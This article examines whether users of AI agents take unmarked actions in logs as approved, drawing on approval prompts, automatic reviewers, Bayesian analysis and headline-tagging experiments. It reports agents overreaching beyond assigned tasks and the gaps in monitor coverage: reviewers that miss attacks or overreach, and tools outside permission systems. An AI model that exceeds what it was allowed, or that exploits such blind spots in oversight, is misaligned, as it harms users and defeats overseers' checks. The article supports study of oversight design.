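# Missing oversight signals in AI agent interfaces: do users read them as approval?

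## What agent interfaces mark and what they leave unmarked

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by acting on a user's accounts, files and devices. A person might ask one to book a trip or clear an inbox, and the agent then takes many steps with little further instruction. The interface shows the user these steps but marks only a few of them, with a request for approval, a warning or a note that a reviewer passed them. The rest appear as plain lines. It matters whether users read these plain lines as approved, because an unmarked step may have been checked carefully or not at all.

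### Agents, actions and where users see them

Researchers define "agent" in slightly different ways. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as systems that act "on behalf of a user under limited direct supervision". *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) includes any system that joins a language model to other software so that it can call external tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 products, uses stricter criteria. It requires an agent to pursue a loosely specified goal, make at least three tool calls on its own and have write access to a computer. Write access matters most for oversight because it allows an agent to send a bad email that a chatbot could only draft for the user to send.

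An action is one operation the agent carries out through such a tool, for example reading or deleting a file, sending an email or paying a bill. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, grouped everyday actions by their consequences (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, opening private information), because tools' technical names often don't make clear what the tools do. Yan's 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of these were overreach actions, meaning they went beyond the task the user had assigned.

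Users see an agent's actions in an approval prompt, a running log or a final summary. An approval prompt stops the agent before an action runs so that the user can allow or deny it. A running log, or trace, lists the steps as they happen or afterwards. A final summary gives the outcome and may leave out the steps. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues counted ten agents with detailed action traces, six with summarized reasoning but no detailed traces, and twelve with no usage monitoring or only a notice about a usage limit.

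Some users skip information even when the interface shows it to them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, who are probably among the more attentive users of agents. Of these, 73.9% reviewed the agent's changes by hand and 67.0% looked at logs or reasoning traces. Yet 42.1% of those who answered a later question said they sometimes skimped on reviewing the agent's reasoning or skipped it, because they lacked time or energy or there was too much of it.

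An oversight signal is anything in the interface that shows the user whether an action was checked, by whom or what, and with what result. Approval prompts and warning icons are both oversight signals. A review badge shows that an action was checked and passed. An unmarked action has no oversight signal, whether or not it was checked.

### Four histories of an unmarked action

Interfaces leave actions unmarked largely because asking about each one would interrupt users too often. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) note in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that a single coding request can set off dozens of approval prompts, and a practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Most actions therefore run without a prompt, which can happen in four ways.

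The user may have approved that kind of action earlier under a standing rule, for example by clicking "always allow". Wang and colleagues point out that each such click widens what an agent may do without asking, while the products they studied had no principled way to narrow it again. The rules can also be very broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of the AI company's coding agent had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without a prompt. For 5% of users the rule covered any command, and another 43% had rules with much the same effect.

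When an agent acts without asking the user, an automatic reviewer may have approved the action. Such a reviewer is a model that decides whether an action may run or must go to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes one that handles requests that would otherwise wait for a person. Users do not always know that a reviewer is in use. Michael and Roesner set one chatbot's email permission to "Needs approval", but it created a draft without asking, apparently because a model had judged approval unnecessary.

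A fixed rule may have exempted the action. Developers commonly let whole classes of action run without approval because they consider them low-risk. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform whose agent can read logs and edit files in the user's own project folders freely, while writes elsewhere in the home directory trigger a prompt by default. Actions can also be exempt because no rule covers them. When Yan's participants set rules for the four groups of consequences, 5 of the 18 actions fell outside every group and ran automatically.

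An action may also carry no oversight signal because nobody checked it. Some products have a mode that switches off nearly all checks, and Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent started in such a mode. In other cases, the permission system doesn't cover the agent's actions. Michael and Roesner could find no way to set permissions for an agent that worked through a remote browser, and it opened Gmail without the approval that the same company's ordinary chatbot required.

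Of these, only the automatic reviewer examines the particular action. A standing rule or an exemption applies a decision that somebody made earlier about a kind of action, which can be too coarse. For example, many exemptions would let an agent read a bank statement because the action is read-only, even though it gives the agent access to private financial data. The automatic reviewer also has limits. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic's reviewer still missed 7% of the attacks after repairs, though these attacks were built to defeat it and the rate in ordinary use may be quite different.

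One product can mix these histories. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the company's coding agent first looks for a matching user rule, then applies exemptions for reading and for edits in the working folder, and sends most of what remains to the automatic reviewer. If a user has enabled the mode that skips checks and switches to it partway through a session, that session can include all four histories.

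### One log, four histories

Suppose that a user asks an agent to arrange a work trip to Lisbon and opens the log that afternoon. The example is invented.

```
14:02   Sent email to Hotel Aurora         done
14:03   Read 14 files in "Receipts"        done
14:05   Paid 240 euros to Hotel Aurora     done
14:06   Deleted 3 calendar entries         done
```

The email went out under an "always allow" rule that the user set three weeks ago for a different task. The agent could read the files without approval because the developer exempted everything in that folder. An automatic reviewer compared the payment with the user's request and passed it. The calendar tool came from an add-on that the permission system does not cover, so no person or program checked the deletions. All four lines look alike. The word "done" makes this slightly worse, because it means only that an action finished, but a hurried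 reader could think somebody approved it.

Designers who want to mark such a log have four basic schemes to choose from.

| Scheme | Which actions carry a mark | What a blank can mean | The Lisbon log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-only marking | Those that a check found bad or risky | Passed, or never checked | Four blanks |
| Pass-only marking | Those that passed a check | Failed, or never checked | A badge on the payment, three blanks |
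| Two-sided marking | Those that passed and those that a check flagged | Never checked | A badge on the payment, three blanks |
| Full marking | Every action, including a visible "not reviewed" | There are no blanks | A state on all four lines |

Pass-only and two-sided marking produce the same screen here because no action failed its check. Under two-sided marking, the blank beside the deletions means that no check took place, while under pass-only marking it could also mean that the deletions failed one. A user who does not know which scheme the interface uses cannot tell from the screen how to interpret the blank.

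Coverage is the share of items that someone or something checked. If only a review of the individual action counts as a check, coverage in the Lisbon log is one in four. Counting the standing rule and the exemption as well would raise it to three in four, which is a good reason for interfaces to show what counts as a check.

False assurance means trusting an unmarked item more than the checking behind it warrants. This can happen even when the item is harmless. The three calendar entries may well have been clutter, but a user who believes a reviewer approved their deletion is relying on a review that never happened.

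Real systems may review only a small share of an agent's actions. On its alignment blog, OpenAI writes that most of its coding agent's actions run without approval inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and that its automatic reviewer approves around 99% of the small fraction that need review. In a hypothetical run of 1,000 actions, the reviewer might check 100, approve 99 and stop one. Under flag-only marking, the user would see one flagged action and 999 unmarked ones, only 99 of which were reviewed. The other 900 may be safe, since a sandbox limits the damage an action can do, but then the user's confidence in them should rest on the sandbox.

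### Approval prompts as flag-only marking

An approval prompt holds an action until the user answers. When a system asks about some actions and lets others run, its prompts also sort actions by risk, though few designers probably think of them as labels. Staufer and colleagues found browser agents that asked only at steps such as logging in and paying. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the same principle in three tiers: low-risk actions run and are logged, medium-risk actions trigger a notification with a short window for cancelling, and high-risk actions wait for approval. *PegasusAI Studio* explains that one of its prompts is there because an unprompted write to the wrong settings file could change the agent's own permissions.

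In a system where permission prompts signal risk, a user might reasonably conclude after a few days that an action without a prompt is safe. This is a fair reading of the designer's intentions, but it fails when the prompt is missing for another reason, such as a standing rule the user has forgotten or a tool outside the permission system. In Yan's experiment, 15 overreach actions ran without a prompt because participants had earlier set the relevant group to "allow".

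A user's fatigue can also lead a system to stop prompting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that a system might learn its approval thresholds from the user's behavior and stop prompting for actions the user always approves. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as settled preferences, because practitioners described clicking through familiar requests when tired or under deadline pressure. An adaptive system would stop prompting after enough of these inattentive approvals, and the user might later take the missing prompts as a sign that the actions are safe.

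The inference may be weak in practice. It depends on prompts carrying some information about risk, but Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of them. If nearly all prompts concern harmless actions, the presence or absence of a prompt is poor evidence of whether an action is safe. The inference also requires that only some actions raise prompts. In one arm of Yan's experiment, all 18 actions raised one, so there were no unprompted actions to misread.

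A prompt also differs from a flag in that it disappears once the user answers it. Unless the log records the answer, an action the user considered carefully can later look the same as one nobody saw.

### Extra trust, and whether it is warranted

The question of whether users read missing signals as approval has two parts. The first is whether people trust unmarked actions more because other actions are marked, and the second is whether that extra trust is warranted.

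Testing whether marking some actions makes users trust the unmarked ones more requires comparing two groups. One group sees an unmarked action among marked ones, and the other sees the same action in a log with no marks. General trust in agents would show up in both groups, so the effect of the marking is the difference between them. Most of the relevant research has used other material, such as news headlines, where the increase in belief in unlabeled items is called the implied truth effect.

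Whether users are right to trust unmarked actions more depends on which actions the system checks, how good the checks are, and what happens to actions that fail. If an automatic reviewer examines every action and reliably blocks the bad ones, the extra trust is justified. That trust becomes false assurance if the reviewer is switched off, and the log may look the same as before.

In the field study *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), 45 people used a browser tool in which a second model checked each chatbot reply and flagged problems such as overconfidence. Afterward, 27 of them described more caution or lower trust. But of the five whose trust ratings rose, four attributed the rise to the tool's reassurance or to replies that it had not flagged, and one participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". That comfort may not have been fully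 justified. When Elangovan and colleagues tested the checker on 100 conversations that they had labeled by hand, it was right about whether a conversation contained a problem 75% of the time.

The study had no comparison group. It also examined replies, which a user can reread and ignore, whereas an agent's payment or deletion has already happened by the time the user sees it. Each unflagged reply carried a green label reading "No issues detected", so some of the reassurance probably came from the label rather than from the missing flag.

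## What theory says a missing mark should mean

The usual standard for judging whether users trust unmarked actions too much is a rational observer who knows how the marking works and uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability that an action is safe. This observer learns something from a missing mark whenever safe and unsafe actions go unmarked at different rates.

### The value of a blank under each scheme

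Let p be the chance, before looking at any marks, that an action is safe, meaning that a fully informed user would have allowed it. Let c be coverage, the share of actions that are checked. Checks flag a share d of the unsafe actions they examine and a share f of the safe ones. Suppose for now that the system picks the actions to check at random.

Under flag-only marking, a safe action gets a flag only if the system checks it and makes a mistake, which has probability cf. It stays blank with probability 1 − cf, and an unsafe action stays blank with probability 1 − cd. Bayes' theorem then gives:

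```
P(safe | blank) = p(1 − cf) / [p(1 − cf) + (1 − p)(1 − cd)]
```

Under pass-only marking, a safe action earns a badge with probability c(1 − f). An unsafe one slips through and earns a badge with probability c(1 − d). These terms replace cf and cd:

```
P(safe | blank) = p(1 − c(1 − f)) / [p(1 − c(1 − f)) + (1 − p)(1 − c(1 − d))]
```

Two-sided marking leaves only unchecked actions blank. Random checking skips safe and unsafe actions at the same rate, so a blank is not evidence about safety, and the probability stays at p. The probability is also p for the "not reviewed" state in full marking, but users can understand that state without knowing the scheme.

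Suppose that 90% of an agent's actions are safe, the system checks half of them, and a check catches 80% of unsafe actions and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Out of 2,000 actions, the expected counts are:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Not checked | 900 | 100 |
| Checked and passed | 855 | 20 |
| Checked and flagged | 45 | 80 |

Flag-only marking leaves the first two rows blank. Of those 1,875 actions, 1,755 are safe, so an unmarked action has a 0.936 chance of being safe. Pass-only marking leaves the first and last rows blank. Of those 1,125 actions, 945 are safe, so the chance is 0.84. Under two-sided marking, an unmarked action has a 0.9 chance of being safe, which is what the observer believed at the start.

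Review badges alone should therefore lower trust in the actions without them, while flags or prompts alone should raise it. Since 90% of all actions are safe but only 36% of the flagged ones are, more than 90% of the unflagged ones must be safe. Both effects hold whenever d is greater than f, meaning that the check is more likely to flag an unsafe action than a safe one. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, derived the same pattern for news headlines, including its disappearance once true headlines carry a "verified" tag. A user who trusts unflagged actions somewhat more is therefore reasoning correctly, though the values they assume may be wrong.

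The result depends heavily on those values. With coverage of 10% instead of 50%, a blank under flag-only marking is worth 0.907, hardly more than no information. The result also depends on the quality of the check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's automatic reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Those rates would put the blank at 0.939. The 17% is a rough figure because the company collected the 52 cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, which leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

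People who click through prompts are a much weaker check. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less. Still, with d set to their refusal rate of 0.136 and the other values as before, a blank is worth 0.904. A user learns very little from knowing that a tired person approved everything in the log.

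Agents differ from headlines because a reviewer can block an action instead of marking it. If blocked actions never appear in the log, every line is blank. The chance that a logged action is safe is still 0.936, but without any flags the user may not know that a reviewer exists. Under pass-only marking, blocking removes the failed actions, so only unchecked ones lack a badge, and the chance that an action without a badge is safe rises from 0.84 to 0.9.

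### When the user has the wrong coverage in mind

False assurance arises whenever a user assumes more coverage than there really is for the action at hand. For example, a user might believe that the system checks half of all actions, when the action is of a kind it never checks, like the calendar deletions in the Lisbon log. Under flag-only marking, the user would estimate a 0.936 probability that the action is safe. The true probability is 0.9, because no check took place. Among 1,000 such actions, the user would expect 64 to be unsafe, but 100 would be.

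The gap grows when deletions are less certain to be safe. If only 70% of deletions are safe and the user knows it, believing in half coverage raises the user's estimate of the chance that an unmarked deletion is safe to 79%, nine percentage points above the true rate.

This user may be right about overall coverage, but permission systems cover some tools and leave out others rather than checking actions at random. If 50% coverage means that every action is checked for half the tools and none for the other half, a blank justifies a trust level of 0.977 for the first half and 0.9 for the second. The average over all blanks is still 0.936, so the user's trust is correct on average but wrong for every action. A general statement such as "we review half of what the agent does" would not help, because the user needs to know which tools are checked.

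Under pass-only marking, the same error has the opposite effect. The user believes a missing badge means 0.84 when the true figure is 0.9, and so worries too much. This wastes time but doesn't give false assurance.

### When reviewers choose what to check

Random checking was a convenience. Real systems mostly check what looks dangerous, and this can make an unchecked action safer than a checked one.

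Suppose that half of the 2,000 actions are low-risk and 99% safe, and the other half are high-risk and 81% safe, which again averages 90%. The reviewer checks all the high-risk actions and skips the rest, so coverage is still one half. Under two-sided marking, a blank action now has a 99% chance of being safe. An action with a review badge has only a 95.3% chance, because the high-risk group contains many more unsafe actions and the reviewer misses a fifth of them. A user who prefers badged actions to blank ones would be choosing the less safe group. Under flag-only marking, a blank action now has a 97.3% chance of being safe, because the blanks include both the low-risk actions and the high-risk ones that passed review.

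Unchecked actions can also be riskier than checked ones, since some go unchecked because they are hard to check or because the tool lies outside the permission system. If the reviewer covers only the low-risk half, the probability that an unmarked action is acceptable falls to 0.81 under two-sided marking. Under flag-only marking it falls to 0.901, which removes nearly all the reassurance that random checking would have justified.

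Anthropic's coding agent has elements of both. Its exemption for reading is based on risk, since the exempt tools cannot change anything, so a blank beside a read is fairly good evidence that the action was low-risk. But Anthropic exempts edits inside the project partly because the user can inspect them through version control, software that records every change to a file. A blank beside such an edit is good evidence that the user can recover from it, but weaker evidence that the edit was correct.

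Standing rules have the opposite effect, because a rule that lets any script run would let the most damaging commands bypass the reviewer. Prompts would then be missing most often for the commands that most need checking, so when a session enters automatic mode, the product sets aside the rules it recognizes as this broad. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules is bound to be incomplete.

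How much users should trust a blank depends less on the coverage figure than on the rule for choosing what to cover. If a system skips only harmless actions, a blank deserves more trust than the simple formula gives it, but users can only know this if the interface or its documentation explains the rule.

### The argument that silence is bad news

Economists argued that when someone could easily prove good news but stays silent, the listener should assume the worst. This is a stronger conclusion than the one for pass-only marking.

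In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) describes a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the number. The seller may be vague but may not lie. Buyers take a label reading "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they infer that an unlabeled box is empty. Since the seller gains nothing by being vague, the seller discloses the true number even when it is low.

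*Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) uses films to illustrate this process step by step, which economists call unraveling. If film quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and studios hide every film below 50 from critics, audiences work out that hidden films average 25. Any studio with a film between 26 and 50 would then do better to show it to critics, so the cutoff drops to 25, the average of the hidden films drops to 12.5, and so on until only the worst film stays hidden.

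Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misreport them, and called the buyer's best attitude "extreme skepticism". He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. In one equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing its behavior), the salesman reports the most favorable facts and the buyer assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. An agent's final summary is a bit like the salesman's report. If it lists three checks that the work passed, a skeptical reader would assume that any omitted checks went no better than the weakest of the three. Likewise, if a badge reads only "reviewed", a skeptical reader would assume the most superficial review that fits the word.

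However, the argument depends on strong conditions, eight of which Dranove and Jin (2010) list in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. Among them are that disclosure costs nothing, that sellers have complete information about their own quality, and that consumers form rational expectations about products whose quality is undisclosed. Milgrom adds that the buyer must be able to detect that the seller is withholding information.

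Agent interfaces most clearly fail the condition that the sender knows the quality. A missing badge may mean that the action failed its check, or that no check was run and there was nothing to disclose. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes this as the common reason that unraveling fails in a family of models going back to Dye's in 1985. In these models, a sender with bad evidence can pretend to have none, and a sender who has none cannot prove that.

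Coverage plays this part in the formula for pass-only marking. If every action is checked, a blank can only mean a failed check, and the chance that an unmarked action is safe drops to 0.36 in the worked example. If only half are checked, the unmarked actions also include a thousand unchecked ones, and the chance is 0.84. A visible "not reviewed" state would prove that no evidence exists, provided users can trust that it is accurate.

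*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarizes the standard result that when disclosure is costly, everyone below some threshold of quality stays silent, so those who stay silent include middling cases as well as the worst. Badges cost the developer little money, but a badge on every line takes up screen space and attention, and a developer might leave them off routine actions for that reason alone.

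The motives also differ. Grossman's seller decides what to reveal about each box, whereas an interface applies its marks by a fixed rule, not out of a motive to hide a particular deletion. The argument fits better when applied to a company deciding what to publish about its reviewer. A company that checks every payment has good reason to advertise it and could support the claim with an outside audit. If a company publishes nothing about its reviewer's coverage, users can reasonably assume that the coverage is low.

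In practice, those who withhold information often suffer no penalty for it. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants usually did not post their hygiene reports until regulation required it. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) studied 1,303 widely released films and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10 to 30% more domestic box-office revenue, after allowing for quality and other factors. The withheld films were clearly worse on average and disappointed audiences, which is consistent with some viewers having failed to infer low quality from the missing reviews. Studios choose which films to withhold, so the extra revenue may have other causes. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) also found that many participants trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback.

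### How users may depart from the benchmark

Film audiences had a simple signal and a single decision to make, while someone scanning an agent's log has dozens of lines to read and usually other work to do. Such a user can end up more confident than the rational observer in at least three ways.

The user may not notice the blank. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested how people treat information missing from the screen. A computer drew six numbers between 50 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the numbers that agreed with their guess and left out some or all of those that did not. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it. Suppose someone who guessed "above" ends up seeing 110, 130, 130 and 150. The two missing numbers must be below 100,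 and each has an expected value of 70, so the best estimate is 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130.

Many participants in Enke's experiment ignored the numbers they were not shown. Of those who followed a stable rule, 87% either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. More complicated versions of the task made the neglect worse, and a simple reminder to think about the unseen numbers roughly halved it. Enke concludes that for many people the missing information never came to mind. The finding applies to unmarked actions only by analogy, because the user can see the action and only the result of a check is missing. Still, the effect of complexity suggests that users may be more likely to overlook missing marks in long logs.

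Users may instead notice that a mark is missing and overestimate how much was checked. In Pennycook and colleagues' headline experiments, a substantial fraction of participants thought untagged headlines had been verified. People can also overestimate what a check looks for. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that highlights fallacies in online text. One participant who tried it remarked that readers might assume the rest of the text was fine, though a passage without fallacies can still be false.

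People seem more prone to this kind of error when they don't know the selection rule. In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) asked students to guess whether 10, 40 or 60% of the balls in an urn were red. The computer drew five balls at a time and showed every red one but only a tenth of the blue ones. Students who knew this rule guessed 60% about as often as it was true, 31.3% of the time against a real rate of one third. The share was 53.1% among students who knew only that some draws were hidden, and 56.6% among those who were told nothing about hidden draws. All three groups were about equally confident. For an agent's log, this suggests that stating which actions are not reviewed would help much more than stating only that some are not.

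These two errors cause harm under different schemes. The table uses the worked example's values, with a true coverage of 0.5 and random checking.

| Scheme | Rational observer | User who ignores blanks | User who believes coverage is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-only marking | 0.936 | 0.90 | 0.968 |
| Pass-only marking | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Two-sided marking | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Ignoring blanks produces false assurance only under pass-only marking, where the user misses a warning, and overestimating coverage does so only under flag-only marking. Under two-sided marking, neither error produces false assurance as long as the user knows that a blank means "unchecked". A user who mistakes it for flag-only marking will still read a blank as reassurance.

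The remaining route, which would affect every scheme, is that visible review of some actions may raise trust in the whole system, including the parts that no reviewer checks. A user who watches the reviewer block a bad payment might conclude that the product is carefully built and stop reading the log. This is a conjecture, but it is consistent with Elangovan and colleagues' study, in which some participants attributed their higher trust to the reassurance the checking tool gave them.

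A rational observer would instead infer from the stopped payment that the agent tried to make it. In the worked example, about 6 in every 100 actions should carry a flag. If the user sees twice as many flags and knows how good the checks are, the estimate of p should fall from 0.9 to about 0.73, which lowers the value of a blank under flag-only marking from 0.936 to 0.82. Frequent catches are a reason to trust the unmarked actions less, even though they are the most visible proof that the reviewer works.

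## Experiments on news headlines with partial warnings

In December 2016, Facebook began putting "Disputed" tags on news stories that outside fact-checkers had debunked. Inventing a story takes far less work than checking one, so most false stories were likely to stay untagged, and the news feed became a very large example of flag-only marking. Pennycook and colleagues ran two experiments to test how such tags affect belief in untagged stories.

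### Two experiments with tags on some false headlines

For the first experiment, in the summer of 2017, the researchers recruited 5,271 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant rated the accuracy of 24 headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Twelve were true stories from mainstream outlets, and twelve were fabrications that the fact-checking site Snopes had debunked. A control group saw no tags. The other group saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. Half of this group saw it on one set of six and the other half saw it on the remaining six, so every false headline was tagged for some participants and untagged for others.

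On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered a headline's accuracy rating by 0.032 compared with the control group. Ratings of untagged headlines rose by 0.011, about equally for true and false ones. This implied truth effect is tiny, about a thirtieth of a point on the four-point scale that participants used, but with so many participants it is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.018). The tag's own effect was also small, and Pennycook and colleagues suspect that many participants overlooked the tag or didn't know what it meant. The researchers dropped their preregistered analysis after learning that it could bias the results, but that analysis led to the same conclusions.

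The second experiment, in February 2019, used a much more prominent warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants had all said they were willing to share political content online. Each saw 32 headlines, half of them false, and said whether they would consider sharing each one on Facebook. The instructions explained what the labels meant and that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. One group saw no stamps. A second saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines (flag-only marking). A third also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones (two-sided marking). The table gives the share of headlines that participants would consider sharing.

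| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unmarked | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unmarked | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

Under flag-only marking, willingness to share unmarked false headlines rose by 6.4 percentage points, nearly half as much as the stamp lowered it for marked ones. For true headlines, having no mark raised willingness to share by 3.6 points and a "TRUE" stamp raised it by 5.1, with no significant difference between the two effects.

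Once some headlines carried "TRUE" stamps, the extra willingness to share unmarked ones disappeared, as the researchers' model had predicted. People became less willing to share unmarked headlines than the group that saw no stamps, which the model had not predicted. Pennycook and colleagues take this as a sign that people consider things besides accuracy when they share, such as what their friends will think of them.

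### What participants thought a blank meant

After the sharing task, the researchers asked the two groups that had seen stamps what they thought it meant when a headline had none. Participants could answer that nobody had checked the headline, that someone had checked and verified it, or something else in their own words. In the flag-only group, 38.3% chose "checked and verified", and another 6.3% wrote that an unmarked headline could be either. In the group that also saw "TRUE" stamps, 16.0% chose "checked and verified".

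These answers seem odd given the instructions. The flag-only group had read that both unchecked headlines and headlines found to be true would appear without a label, so the right answer was "either". Hardly anyone gave it, perhaps because they had to write it in. The two-sided group had read that a blank meant "unchecked", but about one participant in six still thought it meant the headline had passed a check. A one-time explanation that fails for some people within minutes will probably fail more often for people who read an agent's documentation months ago.

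Still, participants in the flag-only group who took a missing stamp to mean that a headline had passed a check were reasoning fairly well. Stamps on 12 of the 32 headlines left 20 unmarked, and 16 of those were true. An unmarked headline thus had an 80% chance of being true, compared with 50% for a headline picked at random. The general formula gives the same figure for 75% coverage and a check that makes no mistakes. A careful participant could have worked this out, since 12 stamps at 75% coverage suggest about 16 false headlines. If the 75% applied equally to true headlines, 12 of the 20 unmarked headlines had passed a check, so "verified" was a more accurate reading of a missing stamp than "unchecked". David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the implied truth effect "is actually perfectly rational". The extra trust was misplaced for the four unmarked headlines that were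 false, and those gained somewhat more from being unmarked than the true ones did.

The first experiment measured belief directly, so it allows a rough comparison with the rational observer. Of the 18 unmarked headlines, 12 were true, so someone who knew the design should have raised the chance that an unmarked headline was true from 50% to 67%. Ratings of unmarked headlines rose by 0.011. Participants did not know what share of false headlines had been marked, so they could not have made the full correction, but on average their belief rose far less than the design would have justified.

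An average can hide a minority who rely heavily on the absence of a warning. If the whole 6.4-point rise in willingness to share in the second experiment came from the 38.3% who said that unmarked headlines were verified, the rise among them must have been about 17 points. This estimate depends on that assumption, but it is a reason to worry about some users even where the average effect looks harmless.

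### How many false headlines need a warning

Partial warnings lower belief in the false headlines that carry them and raise belief in the ones that don't. Whether they help overall depends on how many false headlines the checkers reach. Let w be the drop for a marked false headline, u the rise for an unmarked one, and t the share of false headlines with a mark. The average change is u(1 − t) − wt, which is zero when:

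```
t = u / (u + w)
```

With the first experiment's estimates, this gives 0.0112 / (0.0112 + 0.0324), or about 26%. For false headlines in the second experiment, it gives 6.4 / (6.4 + 13.7), or about 32%. Below these percentages, warnings would on average increase belief in false headlines or willingness to share them.

Pennycook and colleagues put the threshold at one-third, which is about right for the second experiment and somewhat high for the first. They also describe the implied truth effect as roughly one-third the size of the warning effect. The two figures are easy to confuse, but that ratio would put the threshold at one-quarter. The threshold is also imprecise. Combining the extreme ends of the first experiment's two confidence intervals gives a range of 8% to 58%.

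The two experiments marked 50% and 75% of the false headlines, both above the threshold, so the warnings did good overall. In the second, average willingness to share a false headline fell from 29.8% to 21.1%, even counting the unmarked ones. The formula predicts harm at much lower coverage, which neither experiment tested, and extending it that far assumes that u stays the same. But u may well change, because the effect may shrink if people believe that most headlines go unchecked, as Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge.

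A rational reader who knew the coverage would have no break-even point. Suppose that half of 200 headlines are true, and that a checker who makes no mistakes examines 10% of them and stamps the 10 false ones. This reader does not believe the stamped headlines at all. Of the other 190, 100 are true, so the reader gives each a 52.6% chance of being true. Average belief in the 100 false headlines is then 47.4%, slightly below the 50% it would have been without stamps. Warnings can raise average belief in falsehoods only if readers give too little weight to the warnings they see or overestimate how many headlines are checked. Participants in the first experiment certainly gave the warnings little weight.

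For agents, the figure to compare with these thresholds is the share of unsafe actions that the system flags. In the worked example with 50% coverage, the reviewer flags 80 of 200 unsafe actions, or 40%, which is above both thresholds. With 10% coverage, it would flag only 8%. However, a flag often stops an agent's action, while participants were still willing to share 16.1% of the headlines stamped "FALSE". If the stamp had stopped all sharing, the second experiment's break-even point would have been 18% instead of 32%. A reviewer that blocks what it flags can therefore miss more unsafe actions before the harm from extra trust in unmarked actions outweighs the reviewer's benefit.

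### Null results, and what they could have detected

Other researchers have looked for the effect and not found it. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues reported an experiment from May 2017 with 2,994 Mechanical Turk participants. Most participants saw nine headlines, six of them false. In the groups with tags, four of the false headlines were tagged either "Disputed" or "Rated false". Belief in the two untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 points on a four-point scale when the tags read "Disputed" and by 0.04 when they read "Rated false". Neither rise was statistically significant, and belief in the true headlines did not change measurably.

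This is weak evidence against the effect. The rise that Pennycook and colleagues found equals about 0.03 on the same scale, which is between the two estimates, and Clayton and colleagues say their study lacked the precision to detect something so small. A better reason for optimism is that their tags lowered belief in marked headlines by 0.24 points ("Disputed") and 0.34 points ("Rated false"), several times the drop in Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment. If we take the spillover estimates at face value, the break-even point would be around 8 to 11%. The larger drop may partly reflect the order of questions, because participants had already rated political statements for accuracy and may have been on their guard.

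Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, tested corrections in user comments. They showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom nine Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. In two of the three groups, comments from other users debunked four of the false posts, and in one of those two groups the comments linked to a fact check. Belief in the two uncorrected false posts rose by 0.04 points in the group without links and fell by 0.06 points in the group with links, but neither change was significant.

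The comments reduced belief in the posts they corrected by only 0.01 to 0.16 points on a four-point scale, and this study could not have detected a spillover a third of that size. There is also good reason to expect no spillover. A "Disputed" tag suggests that an organization is checking the posts in the feed, while a comment suggests that one person happened to object, and few readers would conclude that this person had approved everything else. If that is right, the effect depends on the impression that someone is checking systematically. Automatic reviewers and permission systems for agents do give that impression.

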